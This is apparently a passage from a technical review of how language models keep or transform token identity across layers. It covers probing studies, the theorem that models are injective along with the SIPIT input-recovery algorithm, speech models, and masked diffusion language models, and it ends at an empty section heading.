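For Llama-3, only 5% of the sequences found in Wikipedia and 3% of those found in the Pile were words or entities. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama-3's units are longer because its vocabulary is four times larger, citing examples such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". But the list also includes "an unincorpor", which is not a meaningful unit. The probes also show the drop at the ends of known words in Llama-3, so the problem seems to be that a drop doesn't reliably mark the end of a word.

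### Discarded or replaced

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the state of a word's last piece contains the whole word. They took that state from running text, inserted it into a prompt to repeat a word twice, and let Llama-2-7B continue. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full multi-token word in 64% of cases. For 77.4% of the words, it succeeded with a state from at least one layer.

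These are much the same layers in which the probes lose the tokens. But to write "northeastern", the model has to produce "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" in order. If it can do so from a single state, that state still determines all four tokens, including "astern", the token at its own position. A probe that fails to find "astern" there shows only that the token is no longer encoded in the usual way. To recover "astern" from the word, a probe would have to learn how the tokenizer splits each word, and it had an average of only 13 examples per vocabulary item (428,000 training tokens for a vocabulary of 32,000).

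So "replaced" describes these cases better than "discarded". The replacement appears to come from the feed-forward steps. Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and identified the feed-forward outputs at "ing" that matched the embedding of "eating". When they removed those outputs, in about 5% of the layers, the share of words they could read from the state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random outputs had little effect. The experiment shows that the model adds the word to the residual stream, but not whether it also cancels the embedding of "ing" or only outweighs it.

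The replacement is often incomplete. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a prompt vector for each layer that makes a model write out a name from the state at the name's last token. The best Pythia and Phi models reproduced up to 65% of the names in a set of news texts exactly. For random three-token sequences the best result was 9%, so the last token's state doesn't simply store the tokens before it. A name's frequency in the training data mattered more than its length in tokens. Phi-2 reached 93% when it could also see the original sentence, which suggests that for many names the model relies on the earlier positions for the missing pieces.

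There is also evidence that spelling remains readable in states that represent meaning. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) combined the weights of 80 attention heads in Llama-2-7b that copy exact tokens, and multiplied the state at each word's last token by the resulting matrix. Analogies based on word form, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing", worked better with these transformed states than with the raw ones. A matrix built from heads that copy meanings raised accuracy on capital-city analogies from 47% to 80%. The same state evidently holds both kinds of information in different directions. But the tests mix words that the tokenizer splits with words it doesn't, so they don't show that "astern" in particular is still readable.

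In a left-to-right model, the last piece is the first position with access to the whole word. After "Space", the text could continue with "Needle", "Jam" or "Station", and the state at "Space" can't depend on which one follows. In a model with attention in both directions, any of the four positions in "northeastern" could hold the word. BERT's training recipe would also sometimes require the final state at "astern" to predict "astern" itself, so training would favor keeping or restoring the fragment's identity. The causal mask may therefore explain why token identity is lost mainly at last pieces, and the training objective may explain why it isn't restored in later layers. These experiments can't separate the two effects because all the models are left-to-right.

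### Words from single characters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more extreme test in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, giving models multiple-choice questions split into single characters instead of the usual tokens. At each layer, they compared the state at every character with the input embedding matrix and took the five best matches. A token from the ordinary tokenization counts as recovered if it appears among the matches at any character.

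These are the results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with recovery taken from each model's best layer:

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

Across four sets of questions, recovery ranged from 51.1% to 96.8%. The measure is generous, since a question of 100 characters allows 500 matches per layer. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the characters in each token, and report that their main conclusions held. Long tokens are harder to recover, especially in Qwen, where the score falls from 86% for two-character tokens to 39% for tokens of five or more characters.

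The models' answers also depend on the recovered tokens. The researchers removed the component along a token's output embedding from the states at that token's characters, starting at a chosen layer and continuing through all later ones. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in the early layers and hardly at all when they started late. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens are recoverable in the early layers, yet removing those accounts for most of the drop in accuracy. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers reduced recovery in all three models.

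But the score is a poor predictor of how much accuracy different models lose. Qwen recovers fewer tokens than Llama but loses far less accuracy on all four sets of questions, perhaps because it represents many tokens in a form that can't be decoded with the input matrix.

The experiment supports one half of the replacement account, that a position can take on the identity of a larger unit. It doesn't show the other half, because Yang and colleagues didn't measure whether the characters become harder to read at the same positions. In addition, their targets are the tokenizer's tokens, so with Llama-2's tokenizer the targets for "northeastern" would be its four fragments, not the word.

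### Other model families

Feucht and colleagues ran their probes only on the two Llama models. The later studies of other model families don't repeat those probes, but they do replicate the formation of the word. Kaplan and colleagues found similar trends in Mistral-7B and Yi-6B. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found attention heads in Llama-2, Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Pythia that copy whole words and generally attend to their last pieces. Separate heads copy exact tokens, and when 32 of these were disabled, Llama-2 paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied word for word.

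*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) reports the widest test, covering twelve models from eight families. Busigin and Pinter split words that are normally one token and measured how closely the state at the last piece came to match the intact word's state near the top of the network. They then swapped parts of the computation between words. In Llama-2-7B, "po" + "or" becomes "poor", but "err" + "or" does not become "error". Copying the attention output at "or" from the first word into the second, in a single early layer, moved the second word's final state 53% of the way to "poor". The feed-forward step then combines this signal with the embedding of "or".

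All twelve models divide the work in this way, but at different speeds. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed 1 to 5 layers to complete most of the change from last piece to word. Models that learn a vector for each absolute position, such as GPT-2 and OPT, needed 5 to 10. All twelve predict the next token, so how early a last piece turns into its word depends on the architecture as well as the objective.

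Llama-2 fails to recover the word from some splits. Busigin and Pinter found that after "ad" + "vanced", it continues much as it does after the intact "advanced", but after "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". In the second case, the last piece seems to have kept its own identity. If so, the erasure probes should find "d" more easily than "vanced", but none of these studies tested this. Busigin and Pinter also left out words like "northeastern" because they have no single-token version to compare with.

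### Averages over all tokens

If 30% of the tokens in a text are last pieces, and a probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 10% on them but stays at 90% on the rest, its average accuracy falls to 66%, which describes neither group. When different words also take different numbers of layers to form, the average declines smoothly even though each last piece changes abruptly. Feucht and colleagues' probes do show a gradual decline on ordinary Pile text. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports a mid-depth low that is also an average over last pieces and other tokens.

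The mix of tokens depends on the tokenizer, so averages from different models are hard to compare. BERT's tokenizer splits far fewer English words than the tokenizers of several newer left-to-right models do, so the averages could differ even if both kinds of model treated each kind of token the same way.

The 2019 comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because its three models shared a vocabulary. Its estimate also covers only the 1,000 most frequent subwords, most of which are probably whole words. Some can still be last pieces, as "Wars" is in "Star Wars", but such cases seem unlikely to account for most of the fall in the left-to-right curve.

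## Exact recovery of the input from hidden states

When a probe fails to find "astern" at the end of "northeastern", the hidden state there may still determine the token. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that a left-to-right model almost never maps two different prompts to the same hidden state. This suggests that no layer loses the identity of a token, and that the falling curves from 2019 reflect something other than the amount of information.

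### What the theorem states

Let r(s; θ) be the top-layer state at the last token of a prompt s, in a left-to-right transformer with weights θ. The theorem states that, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the maximum length, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. The probability refers to the random choice of starting weights. Mathematicians call a mapping with this property injective.

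Most of the assumptions are mild. Each hidden state must contain at least four numbers, and each layer must have at least one attention head. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must use gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning it equals a power series around each point. This is true of softmax and of the activation functions in the feed-forward steps of all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen3.

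The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, the activation function of the original transformer, because ReLU has a kink at zero. The left-to-right model in the 2019 experiment follows the original transformer's design, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the proof to every layer and also leaves out ReLU, but expects similar results for it.

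Although the theorem is about the last token of a prompt, it applies to every position. The causal mask hides later tokens, so the state at "all" in "Thanks for all the" is the same as the last state of the shorter prompt "Thanks for all". That state therefore determines "all" and both words before it.

### Why two prompts almost never collide

The proof starts with two fixed prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights:

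h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A model built from real-analytic components is itself real-analytic, and so is h. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume. For example, suppose a model has no layers and represents two words by single numbers, a and b. Then h is (a − b)², and the words have the same representation only on the line a = b, which has no area in the plane of possible values.

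The proof still needs one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If they end in different tokens, setting all the layers' weights to zero works, because each layer then adds nothing and the residual stream carries the last token's embedding to the top. "Thanks for all the" and "Thanks to all the" end in the same token, so one attention head in the first layer has to attend from the final "the" to the second word and add a signal that depends on that word. The number of prompt pairs is finite, so the set of weights that cause a collision between any pair still has measure zero.

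The second step is that random starting weights have zero probability of falling in a set with zero volume, just as a random point in a square has zero probability of lying exactly on the diagonal.

Training might still move the weights there. If the loss were θ²/2, for example, a gradient step of size 1 would send every starting value to 0, while a step of size 0.5 would only halve it. In general, a step of size η replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), and it can flatten a region only where

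det(I − η∇²L(θ)) = 0

This determinant is also a real-analytic function of the weights. Nikolaou and colleagues show that it is positive when all the weights are zero, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, a step can stretch or bend a region but cannot flatten it to zero volume, so the probability of a collision stays at zero.

The argument doesn't depend on what the model learns. Its conclusion is the same before, during and after training, so it can't explain why probes recover tokens more easily from some layers than from others.

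### Exceptions and rounding

One can build exceptions by hand. If two vocabulary items have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other leaves every state unchanged. Equal position embeddings can also cause collisions if the other weights suppress all other information about position.

Real models also depart from the assumptions because computers store numbers with limited precision. Von Strauss notes that the proof does not cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates, both common in training.

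Rounding forces some different prompts to share the same hidden state. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 items, so specifying each token takes up to 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are therefore more possible prompts than possible states. But the current token's identity needs only 17 of the 65,536 bits, so a state has ample room for it.

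### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other text, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs. They tested six models, counting the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families as one each, and found no collisions at any layer. These are the smallest distances in four of the models:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
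|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 1.274 for Llama's last layer and 1.136 or 1.146 for Mistral's. In both models, the closest pairs were pieces of Python code that differed only in line breaks at the end.

Most pairs in this test differ in many tokens. Two further experiments change only the last token, so they are more relevant to token identity. In one, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every vocabulary item to each. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. In the other, they gave each of 100 prompts 1,000 different last tokens and ran them through GPT-2 Small. The smallest distance between the states of two of these tokens,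 averaged over the prompts, grew from 1.85 after the first layer to 2.50 after the sixth and 4.64 after the twelfth.

So the current token makes a larger absolute difference to the state at the top of GPT-2 than at the bottom, but that doesn't make it more prominent, because the states also grow. Von Strauss compared whole prompts in Llama 3 and Qwen models and found that the growth in distances between their states mostly disappears after dividing by the average length of the states at each layer. In a small GPT-2 that he trained from scratch, the rescaled distances showed no steady change during training.

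Final states even keep details of the input that don't affect the prediction. Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different passages before "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", which the models always completed with "dog". The two closest final states were still 3.5 apart in Mistral and 6.2 in Llama.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared hidden states from TinyLlama-1.1B run in two 16-bit number formats, which round differently. The two versions of the same state were 0.002 apart at the bottom of the network and 0.92 apart at the top. A difference of 0.92 is about as large as the smallest gaps in Llama and Mistral, though the comparison is rough because TinyLlama is a different model. Telling the closest prompts apart may therefore require computing the states in the same format.

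Rounding hidden states too coarsely can make the states of different prompts identical. When von Strauss rounded every number in the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits, all the sampled prompts stayed distinct. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided, mostly in the deepest layers. The 16 levels had to cover the full range of values in a layer, so a few extreme values could make the steps too coarse to distinguish the others. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights instead of the states and found no collisions even at 4 bits.

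### SIPIT on a two-token prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also present an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "fish" and "swim", the prompt is "the fish", and we have the hidden states at both positions after some layer.

SIPIT begins with the first position. It runs the model up to that layer on each of "the", "fish" and "swim", and compares each result with the first stored state. Only "the" reproduces it. SIPIT then keeps "the" and tries "the the", "the fish" and "the swim". Only "the fish" reproduces the second stored state.

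With a three-token vocabulary, SIPIT needs at most six tests to recover a two-token prompt, compared with nine possible prompts. The advantage grows quickly with prompt length. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, SIPIT needs at most about a million tests, while there are around 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

To avoid trying tokens at random, SIPIT puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token's embedding. It uses the gradient to move this vector so that the resulting hidden state gets closer to the stored one. It then tests the nearest vocabulary item that it hasn't ruled out. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it found the right token after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average.

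It recovered all 100 GPT-2 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Testing tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took over an hour on average. An earlier gradient-based method, adapted for the comparison, recovered none.

SIPIT also recovered random token sequences, in one test faster than ordinary sentences. It therefore doesn't depend on guessing which words are plausible, whereas a probe trained on ordinary text might.

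Tokens can be hard to read from their states even when they can be recovered perfectly. SIPIT needs the model's weights, the stored states at all positions, and the tokens it has already recovered, whereas a probe normally gets one state and must work in any context. SIPIT recomputes exactly what the preceding text contributes, so it only has to find the token that accounts for the rest of the state. In principle, the last state alone determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

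### When the search fails

Even when a hidden state contains exact information about the input, a search may fail to recover it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tests a variant of the search on the top-layer states of GPT-2 Small. This method also moves an adjustable vector towards the right embedding, but it tests real tokens only after the vector has stopped moving. It then tries the nearest candidates and keeps the first one that reproduces the stored state, or the nearest one if none does.

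These are the results for 10-token prompts from web text, where a prompt counts as recovered only if all ten tokens are right:

| Maximum search steps per token | Maximum candidates per token | Prompts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the last improvement mainly to the longer candidate list. The extra steps also seem to help, because another test that used 2,000 steps but still only 2,000 candidates recovered about 84% of prompts.

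Frequent function words and punctuation caused most of the failures, with "the", the comma, "and" and "of" among the worst. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of such words lie close together, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong word. But they report the number of failures for each word, not its failure rate. Common words have more chances to fail, so the counts may exaggerate how hard these words are to recover.

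The method missed some tokens even though the states contained enough information to identify them. On a shared set of 100 prompts, its most thorough version recovered 96%, while SIPIT recovered all of them. Wrong tokens were also easy to detect by feeding the recovered tokens back into the model. The right tokens reproduced the stored states almost exactly, while a wrong token left an error many orders of magnitude larger.

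### Constant information and falling curves

If a state Z determines its token X, knowing the state leaves no uncertainty about the token. The mutual information I(X; Z) then equals the full entropy of X at every layer, as Goldfeld and colleagues found for simpler networks. The 2019 estimate uses only the cluster C that the state falls into. Since the state determines its cluster, the information splits into two parts:

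I(X; Z) = I(X; C) + I(X; Z | C)

The first part is what we can learn about the token from the cluster, and the second is what we can further learn from differences between states within a cluster. The total is constant, so when the first part falls, the second rises by the same amount.

In the earlier example, "is", "are", "was" and "were" each have probability 1/4. If each verb has its own cluster at a low layer, the clusters provide 2 bits about the verb and the differences within them add nothing. If "is" and "are" share one cluster at a higher layer, and "was" and "were" share another, the clusters provide 1 bit and the differences within them provide the other. The estimate based on clusters falls from 2 bits to 1, but the hidden state still identifies the verb.

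The GPT-2 measurements are compatible with this. They compare tokens after the same preceding text, so every difference between the states comes from the token. The clusters mix states from thousands of contexts, so two tokens can move further apart in any given context and still end up in the same clusters more often.

The same reasoning applies to the next token. After the first layer, a state in a left-to-right model already determines all the text up to its position, so its true information about the next token is the same at every later layer, even though the 2019 estimate rises with depth. The information bottleneck formula, with the next token as the target, also gives every layer the same value. It can't describe a gradual exchange of information about the current token for information about the next one unless noise or limited precision makes small differences unusable. Nikolaou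 and colleagues likewise argue that learning can't consist purely of compressing the input from layer to layer.

Falling probe scores have a similar explanation. If the hidden state determines the token, every mistake the probe makes comes from the limits of the probe or its training data.

### What remains of the claim that models discard tokens

In left-to-right models that meet the theorem's assumptions, no layer removes the token's identity in the sense of mutual information. But we learn little about the model from knowing only that the identity is present somewhere. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how uninformative such findings can become when the function used to read the hidden states is unrestricted.

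One study tested whether a network contained the steps of a proposed algorithm by transforming its hidden states, swapping parts of them between inputs, and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear transformations worked much less well at the third layer than at the first two. This decline disappeared with more flexible transformations. But flexible transformations also gave near-perfect results on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task, so they can find steps that a network doesn't use.

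It is therefore more useful to ask which decoders can recover the token, and how many training examples they need. The network's own layers can also extract only some of the information in a hidden state. An attention head computes its queries, keys and values from hidden states with linear maps, and the output matrix is another linear map. If the states for "is" and "are" differ only in a way that barely changes the results of these maps, the difference will have little effect on what the model does next. The model can then, in practice, discard the token's identity even though the state still contains it.

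Wettig and colleagues changed only the masking recipe and found that token identity became prominent again in the layers near the top of some models but not others. The theorem does not contradict this evidence that the training objective matters, because the theorem concerns whether two hidden states are equal, while the estimate concerns how the states are arranged.

The theorem also does not support the opposite claim, that all objectives preserve tokens equally well. A linear probe can recover 95% of the tokens from one model's hidden states and 50% from another's, even though both models keep every token distinct. That difference may affect how well the states work on a new task, especially if the weights stay frozen.

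### Does the theorem reach bidirectional encoders?

Nikolaou and colleagues prove their result only for left-to-right models. Słowikowski and Majewski describe the question as open for encoders with attention in both directions and for encoder-decoder models, but much of the argument should carry over. To separate two texts that have different tokens at position i, one can again set all the layers' weights to zero, so that the state at i is just the embedding, whatever the attention pattern. If the components are real-analytic, random starting weights would then almost never give two such texts the same state at i.

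Sutter and colleagues prove a closely related result for transformers with random weights. If two texts have different tokens at a position, their hidden states at that position differ after every layer. Each state therefore determines the token at its position, though this is weaker than showing that one state determines the whole prompt.

Neither paper proves the training step for masked prediction or translation. Nikolaou and colleagues analyse gradient descent on a loss computed from the last state of a left-to-right model. Extending their proof would require showing that the determinant from the third step isn't zero everywhere for these other losses too, which seems likely.

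SIPIT itself doesn't work on bidirectional encoders. In "the fish", the encoder's hidden state for "the" also depends on "fish", so SIPIT can't test "the" unless the second word is already known or guessed. Recovering the input then requires either searching over all positions together, as Onoo and colleagues did for BERT, or training a classifier, as Kugler and colleagues did.

If encoders keep every input distinct, the recovery in the 2019 masked model would mean only that the upper layers made a visible token prominent again, not that a state regained lost information about it. The theorem doesn't affect the result for randomly replaced tokens, because the original word isn't in the input.

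## Masked prediction in speech models and diffusion language models

If masked prediction itself makes token identity fall and rise across layers, the same pattern should appear in other models trained this way. Speech models apply masked prediction to sound, and masked diffusion language models apply it to text. The diffusion models differ from BERT, however, in that they usually hide far more of the text during training and can write whole passages.

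### From sound to frames and back

The speech model wav2vec 2.0 learns from recordings without transcripts. Seven convolutional layers turn the sound wave into a sequence of vectors called frames, each covering a few hundredths of a second. A transformer with 12 layers (the Base model) or 24 (Large) then processes the frames with attention in both directions. During training, some of the frames are masked, and the model uses its final state at each masked frame to pick out the right target from a set of candidates. The targets are simplified versions of the original frames.

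Speech frames don't come from a fixed vocabulary, and a spoken word hardly ever produces exactly the same frames twice, so a frame has no identity in the sense that a token does. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, therefore measured how strongly the states at each layer correlate with the frames that entered the transformer. They used PWCCA on about 150,000 frames, with no frames masked.

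The similarity falls through the lower layers and rises again in the upper ones. Pasad and colleagues note that this resembles context encoding and reconstruction in masked text models. They attribute the rise to the training task, which requires the model to recognize a hidden piece of its own input.

In most of the similarity curves, at least one of the last two layers breaks this pattern. The break disappears when the researchers mask some frames and look only at the states at those positions. They suspect that the training objective plays a role but don't work out the details. The break may occur because the loss covers only masked frames, as in the text models that Wettig and colleagues trained only on mask symbols. Those models don't rebuild visible tokens at all, whereas in wav2vec 2.0 visible frames do become more prominent again, except near the output.

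Information about whole words follows the opposite pattern. Pasad and colleagues averaged the states across each spoken word, grouped the averages into 5,000 clusters and estimated the mutual information between the clusters and the word identities, using 500 different words. This information peaks around the middle layers in the Base model and is highest from layer 12 to layer 18 in a Large model trained on 60,000 hours of speech. It then declines towards the top in both models.

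Words are most distinct in the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0, whereas tokens are least distinct in the middle layers of a masked text model. This is probably because a token is a single unit of the input, while a spoken word spans many frames that the model must first combine. Llama similarly combines four pieces into "northeastern". In the upper layers of wav2vec 2.0, words become less distinct again as the model returns to individual frames.

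Fine-tuning removes this return to the input. Pasad and colleagues examined versions of the models fine-tuned to transcribe speech with a character-based loss. Their upper layers move further from the input, and the top six layers of the Large model contain more information about words than before fine-tuning. The attention pattern stays the same, and one version of the Base model used the same 960 hours of recordings for pretraining and fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the objective shapes the upper layers, although fine-tuning also adds training time.

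The researchers used this finding to improve fine-tuning. Resetting the top three layers of the Base model to random weights before fine-tuning it on ten minutes of transcribed speech lowered the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours of speech, resetting only the top layer lowered it from 11.3% to 10.9%. The top layers had apparently become so specialized in matching frames that random weights were a better starting point for transcription.

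### The loss or the target

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, applied the same similarity measure to 11 models, most with 12 or 24 transformer layers. They also measured PWCCA between the states and labels for 39 phones (speech sounds) and 500 words. The results depend on what the model has to predict:

| Source of the target | Models | Return to the input | Phones and words most distinct |
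|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming frames | wav2vec 2.0, XLSR-53, FaST-VGS+ | Strong | In intermediate layers |
| Clusters of states from an intermediate layer | HuBERT, WavLM, AV-HuBERT | Weaker | In higher layers |

In an untrained model, the states changed little from layer to layer, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the return.

The model FaST-VGS learned only to match speech with images, yet its states also return towards the input, and Pasad and colleagues have no clear explanation. It may have inherited the pattern from the trained wav2vec 2.0 model it started from, although it uses only 8 of that model's 12 layers.

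The two groups in the table also differ in their loss. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, separated the loss from the target. Both losses have the form

L = −log [ exp(sim(x, e_c) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(x, e_c′) / τ) ]

Here x is the model's output at a hidden frame, e_c is the vector for the correct label, sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant. HuBERT sums over every possible label, while wav2vec 2.0 sums over only the correct label and 100 distractors from other hidden frames in the same recording.

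Huo and Dunbar trained 12-layer HuBERT models with each loss, in two rounds. The first-round labels came from clusters of standard acoustic features. For the second round, they clustered states from the sixth layer of the first-round HuBERT and trained new models to predict those clusters.

The training round strongly affected how the correlation with word identity changed across layers, while the choice of loss had almost no effect. In the first-round models, the correlation peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7, then fell almost to its starting level. In the second-round models, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many steps as both rounds together still resembled the first-round models, so longer training doesn't explain the change.

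The study's title rules out the training objective, but it uses the term only for the form of the loss. If the objective also includes what the model must predict, as it does in comparisons between next-token and masked prediction, the result is evidence that the objective matters. The new labels retained more information about words and phones than the old ones, and so did the upper layers of the models trained to predict the new labels. However, Huo and Dunbar measured information about words, phones and speakers, and did not measure the return to the input frames.

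### Hiding a random share of the text

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, present LLaDA, a language model with 8 billion parameters trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text, the procedure draws a number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The model then predicts the hidden tokens, using attention in both directions. Its loss is

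L = −E[ (1/t) Σᵢ 1(token i is hidden) · log p(xᵢ | partly hidden text) ]

The indicator 1(…) equals 1 at hidden positions and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over texts, values of t and choices of hidden tokens. In a text of 100 tokens, about 10 are hidden at t = 0.1 and about 90 at t = 0.9. The factor 1/t gives each prediction a weight of 10 at t = 0.1 and about 1.1 at t = 0.9, so the total weight is about 100 in both cases.

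To write a reply, LLaDA starts with the prompt and a row of mask symbols. It predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps some predictions and masks the rest again, often the least probable ones. It repeats this until no mask symbols remain. At each step, the tokens kept so far enter the network as ordinary embeddings.

BERT hides a fixed share of the text, and its loss also includes some visible tokens because of the 80/10/10 rule. LLaDA's loss includes only masked tokens. If the result of Wettig and colleagues applies to LLaDA, the model should lose some of the identity of visible tokens and not rebuild it near the output. Generation doesn't require the model to rebuild it either, because the generation procedure keeps visible tokens regardless of what the model outputs at their positions.

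Dream-7B is a diffusion model that started from the weights of a left-to-right model, Qwen2.5-7B. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) continued training those weights with masked diffusion on 580 billion tokens. They kept Qwen's arrangement, in which the state at position i predicts the token at position i + 1, so that the new training would disturb the existing states less.

Weller and colleagues used the same arrangement when they trained left-to-right models on masked prediction. If "fish" is hidden in "Thanks for all the fish", LLaDA predicts it from the state at the mask symbol, while Dream predicts it from the state at "the". Dream's loss therefore trains some states at visible tokens to predict the next token.

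### What Dream keeps from Qwen

In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) compared LLaDA, Dream and Qwen2.5. They measured the cosine similarity between a token's states after consecutive layers, and between the states of neighbouring tokens at the same layer.

In LLaDA, the states hardly change direction from layer 1 to layer 13, with similarity between adjacent layers staying above 0.95. This similarity then declines and is lowest from layer 24 upwards. Qwen and Dream have no such plateau, and their similarity changes across layers in much the same way. Neighbouring tokens in the lower half of LLaDA also have similar states, with similarity above 0.9, while in Qwen and Dream the states differ noticeably from one token to the next at every depth.

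Goel and colleagues conclude that Dream retains the organization of the left-to-right model it started from. The close match between the curves makes this plausible, but LLaDA and Dream also differ in which state they use to make the prediction, and Ye and colleagues chose Dream's arrangement to preserve Qwen's states. Training a model with Dream's arrangement from scratch would help separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the arrangement. LLaDA is also the only diffusion model in the comparison that was trained from scratch, and its training data differ from Qwen's.

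Neither similarity measures token identity. Suppose the states of two neighbouring tokens share a component of length 3, and each also has its own component of length 1, perpendicular to the shared one and to the other token's. Their cosine similarity is 9/10. Subtracting the shared component reduces it to 0, so a probe could easily tell the tokens apart. In LLaDA, many neighbouring positions may also contain the same mask symbol during generation, which would raise their similarity. This can't fully explain the contrast with Dream, because Dream's input contains mask symbols too.

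Small changes between adjacent layers can also add up to a large change over many layers. If each layer adds something perpendicular to everything before it and the cosine similarity between adjacent layers is always 0.95, the similarity between layers 1 and 13 is 0.95¹², or about 0.54. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that cosine similarity doesn't measure how much information the states contain.

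They also tested whether the models could do without the layers that change the direction of the states least. They skipped several of these layers, never two in a row, and measured the share of the original accuracy that remained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Layers skipped | LLaDA, instruction-tuned | Dream, base | Dream, instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
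| 2 | 95% | 101% | 91% | 82% |
| 4 | 94% | 68% | 18% | 42% |
| 6 | 94% | 22% | 4% | 6% |

Removing six layers harms LLaDA far less than the other models, though six is a smaller share of its 32 layers than of their 28. The experiment gives no direct evidence about token identity, because a network could preserve a token's identity and still fail when it loses a layer, or lose much of that identity and still answer correctly.

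### Changes during conversion

In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) found larger changes during conversion. They compared Qwen2.5 with Dream, and Llama-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA, the diffusion model made from it. They altered part of an input and estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributed to the resulting change in the answer. For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 most influential connections.

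They then calculated the overlap, meaning the number of connections that two models shared divided by the number that appeared in either. They also calculated the average depth of the connected components, weighting each layer by its influence:

| Task | Overlap, Qwen and Dream | Average layer, Qwen → Dream | Overlap, Llama and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, Llama → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
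| Choose the right name in a story | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Give a later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Build a sum with a given result | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Fill a gap in a text | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means that about 320 of the 1,000 connections are the same, while 0.008 means about 16. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves more of the original computation when the preceding text is enough to find the answer, and that the computation moves to lower layers when the answer depends on the whole sequence. The changes in depth support this conclusion better than the overlaps do, since Qwen and Dream share more connections when filling a gap than when choosing a name.

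This is compatible with Dream's similarity to Qwen. Cosine similarity reflects whatever dominates the states, while the influence scores measure which parts matter for a particular answer. A few important connections can change without much effect on the average direction of the states. Kong and colleagues also stress that conversion changes the objective, the data and the way the model produces its answers, so they don't attribute the results to the objective alone. Their scores measure influence on an answer and don't show whether a visible token is still readable at any layer.

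### Visible tokens in LLaDA

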